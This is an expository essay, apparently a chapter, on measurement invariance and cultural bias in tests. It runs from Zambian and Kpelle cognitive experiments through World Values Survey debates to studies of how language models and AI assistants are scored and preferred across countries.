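The Chewa idea of *nzelu* and the Luo terms for intelligence show that people can disagree about what to measure. Even if they agreed, they would still have to decide how to measure it. A child's result on a task as simple as copying a shape can depend on the materials the child has to copy it with.

### Pencil, wire and clay

Robert Serpell had Zambian and English schoolchildren reproduce patterns by drawing with a pencil, bending strips of wire and modeling clay. The English children did significantly better with the pencil, the Zambian children did significantly better with the wire, and the two groups did equally well with the clay.

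The English children reproduced patterns better with pencils and the Zambian children did better with wire, so a psychologist who tested only one medium would have concluded that one group was better at reproducing patterns overall. A general advantage in seeing or planning a shape should help in every medium, so it can't explain this reversal. Practice can, since English children drew a great deal and Zambian children often made their own toys out of wire.

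The comparison in each medium mixes two things:

gap in scores = gap in ability + gap in practice with that medium

Three media give three such equations, but there are four unknowns, namely the gap in ability and a gap in practice for each medium. The results therefore show that practice matters, but they are not enough to determine the gap in ability. Treating clay as the fair test, and concluding that the children were equally able, requires assuming that they had equal practice with clay. Analysts make the same kind of assumption when they choose anchor items.

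Pictures can have a similar effect. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes an experiment in which Deregowski and Serpell asked third-graders in Aberdeen and Lusaka to sort four toy vehicles and four toy animals, or photographs of them. With photographs, the Scottish children divided the two main groups into smaller ones unprompted, while many Zambian children did so only when asked. With the toys, this difference disappeared, but the children still differed in how well they explained their sorting. Of the Scottish children, 95% could adequately explain why they had separated passenger vehicles from cargo vehicles, compared with 29% of the Zambian children.

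### The same pattern on paper and in objects

Finding test materials that children already know takes local knowledge. The developers of a Zambian screening test for children up to five tried replacing pencil tasks with cutting paper, and rural children did badly at that too. Their parents explained that they didn't let small children handle scissors.

Zuilkowski and colleagues had more success with a test of pattern reasoning. In the original version, children saw a printed row of circles, squares and triangles and pointed to the option that continued it. A nationwide sample of more than 2,700 Zambian six-year-olds got very few items right. The researchers then used familiar solid objects to build patterns with the same logic. The average score rose from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 10, and the most common score rose from 1 to 5.

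Different children took the two versions, two years apart. The samples were closely comparable, but the later children might have been better at reasoning, perhaps because more of them had been to preschool. The results for single items make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Items 2 to 7 all used the same alternating pattern. On paper, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 13% across these items, while with objects it fell only from 59% to 43%. In the one-parameter item response model, a general rise in ability raises the logarithm of the odds of success by the same amount on every item. A rise that lifted item 2 from 49% to 59% would lift item 7 from 13% to only about 18%, far short of 43%. This calculation is rough because it treats each sample as one average child, but the discrepancy is large. Something about the printed version made the later items especially hard. The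 new version changed both how familiar the material was and how solid it was, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

A better format doesn't guarantee that a test measures what local people mean by intelligence. In the Panga Munthu ("make a person") test, Zambian children model a human figure in clay, and a tester scores its detail. Among 60 urban preschoolers, the scores correlated at .75 with a teacher's ratings of their intelligence. Among rural children, the correlation with parents' ratings was .21. The parents may have thought intelligence included more than modeling skill and knowledge of the body. But each parent rates one child by their own standard, while a teacher applies the same standard to many children, and this difference alone would weaken the correlation.

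### Twenty words in Liberia

Travelers and anthropologists had long believed that people without writing had extraordinary memories, and the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett proposed that they remembered by rote. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) tested these ideas among the Kpelle, many of whom were rice farmers. They used free recall, in which an experimenter reads out a list and the participant repeats as much of it as possible in any order.

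The team chose the test's content carefully. John Kellemu, who grew up in a traditional Kpelle town, asked elders questions such as "a banana is a what?" until he could chart how Kpelle speakers classify things. Cole and colleagues explain that they needed the chart to tell whether people were failing to group words by category or grouping them by categories the researchers didn't know. The main list had twenty everyday items, five each of tools, foods, utensils and clothes.

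In the first results, Kpelle participants recalled an average of 7.0 items on the first of five trials and 8.8 on the last, across the main list and a second list of unrelated items. They didn't tend to recall foods with foods or tools with tools, which psychologists call clustering. They didn't work by rote either, because the order in which they recalled items was unrelated to the order in which they had heard them. American schoolchildren began at about the same level, but all except the youngest improved more with repetition and clustered more. A single-trial experiment would therefore have shown almost no gap in the number of items recalled.

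Offering the Kpelle more money didn't improve their recall, so lack of effort probably wasn't the problem. In one experiment, the researchers offered some adults up to 25 cents on top of a flat 35, at a time when 75 cents was a good day's wage. In another, they added a pebble to the participant's pile for each correct word and paid for the pebbles. People named more things that weren't on the list, but remembered no more of the words that were on it.

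A change in how the experimenter asked for the words had a much larger effect. Kpelle schoolchildren aged 10 to 14 heard the usual list, and one group then had to recall it one category at a time, first all the tools, then all the foods, and so on. They recalled 16.6 items on the first trial, against an average of about 11.5 for children who recalled freely. Both groups had heard the list in the same way, so the children who recalled freely had probably stored more words than they could retrieve. Mentioning the category names before or after the list made no difference. On the fifth trial the experimenter stopped asking by category without warning, and the group still recalled 15.4 items, compared with 12.9 for the rest, so the first four trials had taught them a method they could use unaided.

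American children also remembered more of the list when they had to recall it by category. A procedure that raises one group's scores may raise the other's by as much and leave the gap unchanged. To show that the ordinary procedure exaggerates a difference between two groups, researchers therefore have to test both groups with both procedures, as Serpell did with his patterns.

The experiment with chairs shows how fragile such results can be. An experimenter held each object over one of four chairs. In a pilot study, children recalled more objects when each category had its own chair than when chairs were assigned at random. The team then repeated the experiment with a new experimenter in a district where more people had been to school.

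| Procedure | Kpelle participants | Items recalled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| List read aloud, main list | Children and adults, some schooled | 8.7 per trial |
| List read aloud, free recall | Schoolchildren aged 10–14 | About 11.5 per trial |
| List read aloud, recall by category | Schoolchildren aged 10–14 | 16.6, rising to 17.6 |
| Objects over random chairs, pilot | Schoolchildren aged 10–14 | About 12 per trial |
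| Objects over chairs, all conditions, repeat | Participants in another district | 17–18 per trial |

In the repeat, everyone did well, even with a single chair. The experimenter and district were different this time, and people recalled five or six more items than in the pilot's random condition, about as large a gain as any deliberate change of procedure produced. Further work traced the effect of the chairs largely to how the experimenter behaved around them. Cole and colleagues report all this, but the account in *Culture and Thought* three years later mentions only the high recall.

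Stories gave a clearer result. In one, each suitor brings a chief's daughter gifts from a single category. In another, a bride lays the same twenty objects along a path so that her family can find her. Cole and Scribner report that listeners recalled the gifts by category and the objects on the path roughly in order. Listeners could evidently organize their recall either way when the story gave them a reason to. This result concerns the order of recall and is not evidence that stories help people remember more items.

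### What schooling changed

Children in the second to fourth grades recalled only slightly more than children who had never attended school. High-school students recalled far more than unschooled people of the same age, kept improving, and increasingly grouped related items together. The researchers placed the change between the fifth and eighth grades. However, few Kpelle reached high school, and those who did often lived away from home, so the effect of schooling is hard to separate from the effects of selection and a different way of life.

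Sylvia Scribner gave people two minutes to study 24 objects to see whether they would group them as a way of memorizing them. Cole and Scribner report that only 3 of 20 villagers, compared with 10 of 20 high-school students, arranged the objects in groups after carrying them to another table as instructed. Without that instruction, only 3 of 20 students did so. Almost all the villagers named the objects and rehearsed the names, so they had a method for memorizing, though not the one the test rewarded.

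In another of Scribner's studies, people sorted 25 objects into groups that "go together." High-school students sorted almost entirely by category. Farmers from a village on a road and villagers with paid jobs mostly did too, although none of them had been to school. Farmers from a village five hours' walk from the road sorted by category much less. Overall, the unschooled adults sorted by category at least as much as schoolchildren aged 10 to 14, so school can't be the only way people learn to do it. School had a clearer effect on how people explained their groups. Cole and Scribner note that 70% of the remote villagers gave reasons unrelated to the objects, such as "my sense told me to do it this way."

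Mano farmers, neighbors of the Kpelle, had trouble finding a second way to sort cards printed with colored shapes. When they sorted bowls of rice that differed in size, type of rice and polish, they did about as well as schoolchildren did with the cards. Bowls are also solid objects, while cards are pictures, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as the Zambian pattern test.

### "How would a fool do it?"

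*How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) quotes the best-known story about the Kpelle, as Malcolm Gladwell told it in *The New Yorker* in 2007. In his version, Michael Cole and some colleagues asked Kpelle people to sort food, tools, containers and clothing. The Kpelle put a potato with a knife, because a knife cuts a potato, and said a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the Kpelle sorted everything into the expected categories.

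The usual source for the story is a 1975 chapter, *Cognitive Development in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, by Joseph Glick, who co-wrote the 1971 book. Glick describes an incident with an exasperated experimenter and doesn't say how many people heard the question or answered it that way. Cole and Scribner discuss Kpelle sorting at length in their chapter on classification but don't mention the incident.

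The story also fits poorly with Scribner's data if it is meant to describe Kpelle farmers in general, since those from the road village mostly sorted by category without any mention of fools. Her instructions might partly explain this, because she required at least three objects in a group, which ruled out pairs like the potato and the knife. The incident may well have happened, but it is weak evidence that people who don't sort or recall by category may still be able to do so. Other evidence supports that claim better.

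### Whose tricks, and whose conventions

Wober contrasted the question "how well can they do our tricks?" with the question of how well other peoples can do their own, such as wire modeling. But if each country gets its own test, there is no common scale, so researchers avoid an unfair comparison only by giving up comparison altogether. Serpell's design avoids this problem by giving both groups both kinds of task. It shows how much the groups' ranking depends on whose task is used, though it doesn't produce a single ranking.

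Patricia Greenfield, who studied how Wolof children in Senegal classify things, thought the problem lay in the testing situation as well as the materials. In *You Can't Take It with You* (1997), she argued that ability tests depend on conventions that tester and test-taker must share. They have to agree on what makes an answer good and on whether knowledge belongs to the individual, who must therefore answer alone. They must also understand questions the same way, including questions the tester already knows the answer to. If they don't share these conventions, a low score may reflect a misunderstanding.

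The instructions probably affected the results of the card-sorting studies. The experimenter told participants that their first arrangement was fine and then asked for another. Cole and colleagues wondered how people had understood this request. Someone used to school exercises would know to look for a new rule, but a farmer might reasonably wonder what had been wrong with the old one. Even after the researchers added an elaborate demonstration, only about half of the unschooled participants found a second grouping.

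Scribner (1976) reports in *Situating the experiment in cross cultural research* that by the mid-1970s psychologists had largely given up on taking a fixed experiment abroad and were adapting its features to each place. Greenfield's argument is a convincing objection to comparing raw scores, but it is less convincing as a claim that ability tests can never work across cultures. Kpelle schoolchildren took four trials to learn an unfamiliar way of recalling a list, so testers can sometimes teach a convention before testing. They then need evidence that the teaching worked equally well in each group.

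### A general factor in 31 countries

Scores on different Western tests usually correlate with each other in non-Western countries. They would hardly do so if format and convention mattered so much that the tests produced only noise there. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) collected existing data on more than 50,000 people from non-Western, nonindustrialized countries. They used exploratory factor analysis to find the smallest set of underlying factors that can account for the correlations among tests. The general factor, or *g*, is what all the tests in a battery have in common.

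RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025) reports that 71 of 97 samples produced a single factor in the first analysis. The other 26 first produced several factors, and in 23 of these, the factors correlated well enough to yield one general factor when the researchers analyzed those factors. In total, 94 of the 97 samples (96.9%) produced a general factor. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took eleven tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large.

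This is strong evidence against the view that such tests measure nothing coherent outside the West. But the evidence doesn't cover everything people count as intelligence, because a factor analysis can only find what the tests in the battery share. Many of the batteries were translated or adapted Western tests, and few psychologists add a test of running errands or, as in the Kenyan study, of knowledge of herbal medicine.

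The finding also doesn't make countries' averages comparable. The factor model shows why, with subscripts to number the tests in a battery. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two tests, meaning how far their scores rise and fall together, is

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ Var(ξ)

Correlations between tests don't depend on the tests' intercepts. Suppose every child in one country loses two points on each test because the format is unfamiliar. The country's averages fall by two points, but every child keeps the same position relative to the others, so the correlations and the factor stay the same. The same could happen with a translated AI benchmark if translation lowered every model's score equally. Correlations don't depend on each test's units either, so finding a general factor in two countries doesn't establish that the loadings are equal.

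The samples took different batteries, so the result doesn't establish even configural invariance and is better described as a similar broad structure. Warne and Burningham write that their study can't be used to compare cultures, which would first require evidence of measurement invariance.

Unfamiliarity may contribute to the general factor. If only some children in a sample have been to school, they will tend to do better on every test where school habits help, and the tests will correlate because of this as well as any shared ability. Researchers could check whether the factor weakens among children with equal schooling. In a Utah Valley University statement, Warne concluded, more hopefully, that psychologists could in theory create intelligence tests that work well in many cultures. The object version of the Zambian pattern test is a step in that direction, although all the children who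 took it were Zambian.

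## Value surveys and the dispute over whether comparison needs invariance

Unlike Warne and Burningham, political scientists who study values have compared national averages for decades, and some argue that these comparisons don't require invariance. The argument matters for AI because researchers often describe language models' values with a map that two of these political scientists drew.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

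The map uses data from the World Values Survey, which has given a common questionnaire to nationally representative samples since 1981. The World Values Survey Association reports almost 100 countries and almost 400,000 respondents. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed some of the answers into two axes.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People score as traditional if they consider God important in their lives, oppose abortion, are very proud of their nation, want more respect for authority, and would rather teach children obedience and faith than independence and determination. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. People score toward self-expression if they rank free speech and having a say above order and stable prices, call themselves happy, accept homosexuality, sign petitions, and trust most other people.

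A factor analysis gives each of these ten items a weight on each axis. The weighted answers give every respondent two scores, and a country's position is the average for its respondents. Sweden lies near the top right corner. The United States is also well to the right but much lower, mainly because Americans are more religious. Inglehart and Welzel then defined the cultural zones by drawing borders around neighboring countries on the map, taking into account religion and history as well as the scores.

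Inglehart (2007) attributes the shift toward self-expression to security. Europeans and Americans who grew up after the Second World War, with rising incomes and a welfare state, could take survival for granted, so they gave other goals more weight than their parents did.

Anyone can put the ten questions to a language model, apply the same weights and plot the model as if it were another country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Tao and colleagues found GPT models consistently leaned toward self-expression but varied considerably between traditional and secular values. A study of which AI answers people prefer and another of how raters judge safety also rely on the map. All these uses assume that the questions work the same way everywhere.

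### Items that don't hang together everywhere

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested that assumption in 2016. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), they found that the survey's value measures lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes a similar attempt with Hermann Dülmer in which non-invariance was so great that the models didn't converge.

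The petition item shows how such a failure could mislead. Suppose people in two countries value self-expression equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, both countries average 0.6 for tolerance, but petition signing averages 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, where people can lose their jobs for signing. An index that averages the two items gives the first country 0.6 and the second 0.4. A reader of the map would conclude that people in the second country care less about self-expression, but the difference comes from the petition item's lower intercept there.

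Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected the invariance test. Factor analysis uses a reflective model, in which a construct inside each person causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the researcher defines the construct as the sum of its parts, which don't have to correlate. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, uses alcohol consumption as an example. Beer drinkers may drink little wine, but adding up the units of alcohol still gives a sensible total.

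Welzel and Inglehart also argued that patterns among countries exist in their own right. Their 2005 book, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, had already devoted a chapter to the problem of relating individuals' values to a country's democracy. In a hypothetical example, 20% of people in country A accept divorce and 20% trust strangers, while both figures are 80% in country B. Within each country the two answers are unrelated, so knowing a person's view of divorce doesn't help predict their trust. If an analyst pools equal-sized samples from the two countries, the answers correlate at .36, and the national averages correlate perfectly. Country B is more accepting and trusting even though no trait inside individuals links the two attitudes.

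The example supports Welzel and Inglehart if people answered the questions the same way in both countries. But the same percentages could arise if people in B were just more inclined to say yes. We can't tell which explanation is right from a pattern among national averages.

Values also lack the common unit that alcohol has. Rudnev asks how valuing children's independence could make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A score of 0.5 could mean full marks on one and none on the other, or middling marks on both. He also objects to the idea that if the items correlate in Germany but not in Uganda, Ugandans just don't have articulated self-expression values yet. That reading protects the index from any evidence against it. He points out that Welzel had earlier defended a newer version of the index, emancipative values, by showing that its items had similar loadings across ten cultural zones.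 Similar loadings are evidence for a reflective construct, so they don't support the claim that the construct is formative.

In Rudnev (2016), *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel replies that the logic of internal coherence leads scholars to disqualify measures that are strongly linked to the things they ought to predict. Later tests found that the index of emancipative values as a whole was not invariant, but that the part covering choices such as divorce and abortion could support comparisons under a method that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts.

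### The arithmetic of a closed scale

In *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues offered a different explanation for the failures. Survey scales have a lowest and a highest answer. When almost everyone in a country gives the same extreme answer, there is little variation for a factor analysis to use, however well people understood the question.

Suppose 2% of people in a country accept homosexuality and 50% accept divorce. Even if everyone in the 2% also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers is only

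√[(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.98 × 0.50)] ≈ .14

In a country where 50% accept each item, the correlation could be as high as 1. The loadings would therefore differ between the countries for a purely arithmetical reason.

Meuleman, Zoltak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that this problem has a known remedy. Some factor models treat a yes answer as a sign that an underlying attitude has passed a threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the attitudes rather than between the answers. In the example, everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, which is consistent with a very strong correlation between the attitudes. But the remedy needs enough people on the rare side of the threshold. In a sample of 1,000, the 2% on that side are 20 people, too few to estimate a loading precisely.

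The arithmetic is correct, so a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the items differently, though it isn't evidence that they understood them alike either. For example, an item on accepting homosexuality failed both the metric and the scalar test in Zhirkov and Welzel's (2024) study of attitudes to sexual freedom, *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*. In Libya, an overwhelming majority reject homosexuality, and same-sex relationships are a crime. Ronald Fischer and colleagues consider the item biased there, because people may not want to tell an interviewer that they approve of a crime. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, argue that the item is valuable because it separates repressive cultures from tolerant ones.

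The two sides disagree about what the item should measure, which no invariance test can settle. If it should measure private opinion, fear of the law distorts the answers, but if it should measure the norm that people uphold in public, the law is part of what the survey is meant to capture.

### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

Welzel and his co-authors would judge an index by its nomological validity, that is, whether it relates to other variables, such as democracy, as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. The invented figures below show why.

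| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy score | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| True value level, case A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upward bias, case A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey score, case A | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| True value level, case B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Upward bias, case B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Survey score, case B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In case A, the survey scores correlate perfectly with democracy although the countries' values are identical. In case B, values rise with democracy, but the bias hides the relationship. Random bias would rarely produce either pattern, but schooling, experience with questionnaires and fear of the authorities can all affect answers, and all tend to vary with wealth and democracy. Rudnev adds that anyone who looks for a variable that correlates with national income will find one, and that the correlation doesn't make it a measure of values.

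By 2025, some social psychologists were describing cross-cultural researchers as nearly obsessed with invariance. These psychologists traced the requirement to ability testing, where the aim is to select individuals fairly and group differences are a nuisance. Researchers who compare societies want to study those differences, so they should decide in advance which ones belong to the construct and then try to separate these from method bias.

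Their example was the General System Justification scale, eight statements on whether a society is fair and works as it should, with data from 30 countries. Scalar invariance was acceptable only among the six countries where opinion varied most. They also tried alignment, a method that estimates loadings and intercepts separately for each country and then searches for the solution with the fewest large differences. By this method, 52% of these parameters were non-invariant, above a conventional limit of 25%. The adjusted country scores correlated at only .44 with the raw ones and were slightly higher for Serbia, Greece and Türkiye than for India, which had one of the highest raw scores. The raw scores correlated at .60 with the quality of government, and they tracked two of three outside indicators better than the adjusted scores did.

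These correlations are decent evidence that the raw scores contain real information about societies, but weaker evidence about any single country, because a correlation of .60 leaves 64% of the variation unexplained. India had high scores despite poor government, and most of the correlations rose when it was excluded. Indians may have unusual faith in their system, or the scores may be biased, perhaps because 74% of the Indian sample was male. The main correlations held after adjusting for differences between countries in average age and the share of women, but this adjustment did not address response styles or translation. The approach also needs many countries, because two countries, such as Japan and the United States, differ in too many ways for an outside indicator to help much.

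Bratt compared simple averages with scores adjusted by the alignment method, using trust questions answered by 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. Scalar invariance failed, yet within each round the countries' simple averages correlated with their adjusted scores at .994 to .999 for social trust and .983 to .998 for political trust. The adjustment made almost no difference to a rough ranking of countries on these questions. It mattered more for changes over time in a few countries, such as Belgium, where the two sets of political trust scores correlated at only .786.

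Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in alone. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when interviews resumed. The invariance test didn't detect the problem, probably because the answers had all moved together. It flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust as non-invariant, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The adjusted scores still correlated at .995 with the raw averages, so they must have carried much of the same error.

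Invariance therefore doesn't guarantee a sound comparison, and a useful comparison doesn't always require it. Bratt's results favor Welzel's side on broad rankings of countries, where the differences are large and the samples are very large. They don't help determine whether a small gap between two countries is real.

### Changing the format of the questions

A language model's score on a value survey may be unstable even when the questions and the language stay the same. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions with four-point answer scales, for which they also had human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option, neither of which changes what a question means.

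The answers of all five models changed significantly. Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and found that the shifts frequently exceeded the standard deviation between countries, 0.114. Two studies of the same model could therefore place it nearer to different countries if they used different formats.

The benchmark is low because countries don't differ much on these questions. For comparison, a single step on a four-point scale is 0.333 after rescaling. Khan and colleagues also use an odd measure of the shift, |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where μ is the average answer in each format and w is that format's share of all answers. With equal shares, this gives half the difference between the averages, which understates the shift. If one format supplied 60% of the usable answers and both averages were 0.5, the formula would give 0.10 with no shift at all. People are sensitive to the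 order of options too, so it would be fairer to compare these shifts with people's shifts than with differences between countries.

A second experiment avoided direct questions about values by having the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points had small effects, from 0.031 to 0.088. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770, on a scale from −1 to 1, for letters that differed in long-term or short-term orientation, but only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Reasoning could improve a judgment, so this result isn't purely a format effect, unlike the effect of reversing the options.

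The sharpest contrast came from adding a neutral option to the answer scale. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and found that it ranked nationalities. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences among 11 countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a neutral fifth point, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and every country scored exactly 0.50. The forced choice may magnify a faint leaning, and the neutral answer may be a stock reply that hides one. Either way, the ranking depends on the answer scale and can't safely be read as a fixed property of the model.

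The experiments also cast doubt on summarizing a culture with a few numbers. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then again by fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance, for people as well as for models. The two Inglehart-Welzel axes are not among Hofstede's dimensions, but a model's position on them may also be a poor guide to its other views.

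### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman and colleagues compared newer models directly with individual people, without a map. They used answers from 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024, to 47 questions on topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek answered each question 20 times in English, and the most common answer counted. For each question, the match between a person and a model was

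match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person chose 2 and a model chose 4 on a five-point scale, the match was 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. The person's alignment score with that model was the average match over the questions that all ten models had answered.

Swedes had the highest average scores and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.0896, or nearly half a point per question on a five-point scale. This was wider than the gap between any two social groups in the study, such as Protestants and Muslims or people who live comfortably on their income and people who struggle. Reweighting the national samples to have a similar social makeup hardly reduced the differences between countries.

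Wightman and colleagues invented a model that always gives the middle answer on the scale, to see how far habits of answering could produce such gaps. The model has no values to share, so if one group matches it better than another, that group's answers must lie closer to the middle. Someone who answers 2 and 4 on two five-point questions scores 0.80 with this model, while someone who answers 1 and 5 scores 0.60.

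Social groups differed in how well they matched the midpoint model, but the pattern was unlike that for the real models. For countries, Wightman and colleagues plotted alignment against how extreme people's answers were. They concluded that extremeness doesn't explain their main findings, though it may contribute to some of them. This check can't distinguish habit from strong opinion, because someone who ticks "strongly agree" out of habit is as far from the middle as someone who means it.

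The three highest-scoring models may owe their lead as much to moderate answers as to values that Europeans share. If opinions spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 gets an average match of 0.76, and one that always answers 1 gets 0.60. The ten real models' overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745, and the top three were Mistral Large, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues name Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 as models that tend to answer in the middle, and in the appendix they name Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6.

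The choice of questions also mattered. Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in people's alignment scores, depending on the model, but much less for most models on the 21 questions about abstract personal values. A developer checking whether a model suits Bulgarians as well as Swedes would therefore get different answers from a survey of basic values and a survey of political opinions.

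Wightman and colleagues assume that the questions mean much the same across the countries they studied, citing Alemán and Woods. But Alemán and Woods made an exception only for advanced post-industrial democracies, and they tested a different survey. Other work has found metric invariance for the questions on personal values, but metric invariance isn't enough to compare averages. The lowest alignment scores came from some Balkan and Baltic countries, where the exception is least certain to apply.

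## What people in different countries want from an AI assistant

Value surveys show how people differ on religion, trust or tolerance, but not what they want from an AI assistant. Developers usually call this helpfulness, which may not include the same qualities in every country.

Suppose raters in two countries agree about the qualities of two answers. Answer X scores 5 for directness and 2 for deference, and answer Y scores 3 and 5. The raters form an overall judgment by weighting the two qualities:

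helpfulness = w × directness + (1 − w) × deference

| | Directness | Deference | Helpfulness in country A (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Helpfulness in country B (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Answer Y | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

X wins in country A and Y wins in country B. A single helpfulness ranking would hide this difference, and its winner would depend on the share of raters from each country. With equal numbers of raters from each country, Y wins 3.90 to 3.65. If 70% of the raters come from country A, X wins 3.95 to 3.70.

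Rescaling the scores or asking people to choose between answers can't fix this problem, because people in the two countries actually prefer different answers. Helpfulness here resembles the formative constructs that Welzel and Inglehart defended, and if people in the two countries weight its components differently, they are rating two constructs under one name.

### Control over AI and connection with it

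Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) based *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* on a theory in cultural psychology. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while those with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. The researchers expected European Americans to want control over AI, Chinese people to want connection with it, and African Americans to fall in between.

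The study surveyed 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans in English, and 116 Chinese people in Chinese. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as a home manager or a wildlife-conservation system. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the system did, and how important it was to feel connected to it. They also made nine choices between two descriptions of an ideal AI, for example one with feelings and emotions and one without. Participants scored 2 each time they chose the AI with more capacity to influence people, and 1 each time they chose the other.

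| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

European Americans rated control 1.60 points above connection, African Americans rated it 0.95 points above, and Chinese participants rated the two about equally. A habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain these differences between groups, because it would move both ratings in the same direction. A preference for the midpoint could explain the lower Chinese ratings of control, but not the ratings of connection, where the Chinese average was further from the midpoint than the European American average.

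Ge and colleagues report no test of measurement invariance. They measured control and connection with one question each, so factor analysis could not have tested invariance for either, and the results for each depend on how well one Chinese sentence matches one English sentence. They report an internal consistency of .86 for the nine choices, but that doesn't show that the answers correlate in the same way in each group, and pooling groups with very different averages raises the figure.

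The results for single items give a rough check for differential item functioning. Among European Americans, 24% wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 82% of Chinese participants. For an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, the figures were 20% and 52%. As with the items of the Zambian pattern test, the gap in log odds between the groups would be about the same on every item if a single preference drove all nine choices equally. The gap ranged from about 1.5 to 2.8, but samples this small vary a good deal by chance, so the range only hints at differential item functioning. All nine gaps were in the same direction, however, so no single item can have produced the overall result.

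The Chinese participants were also almost nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and more of them were men (70% compared with 46%). The group differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, a 2024 analysis of about a million social media discussions, reached a compatible result. It found that people in China tended to see conversational agents as a source of pleasure and wrote about them positively, while people in the United States saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings.

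Evidence from more countries doesn't fit a simple division between East and West. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages, mostly about everyday topics such as food. Participants in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil.

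Those averages could partly reflect differences in how people use rating scales. A second study, with 400 people in each of six countries, reduced this problem by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the chatbot and comparing the versions within each country. Some versions had a human name, an informal tone and varying response speed, some were warmer and more empathetic, and some combined all of these traits. In Brazil, humanlike design raised stated trust and the wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with a humanlike style but no added warmth lowered both.

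This suggests that one quality can count in an assistant's favor in one country and against it in another. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory. They compared three versions with a plain one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. About five of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

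### What PRISM found about location

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to collect ratings of real conversations from around the world together with detailed profiles of the raters. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that finds participants for online studies. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations in English with 21 models.

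Participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in general. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated that model on qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

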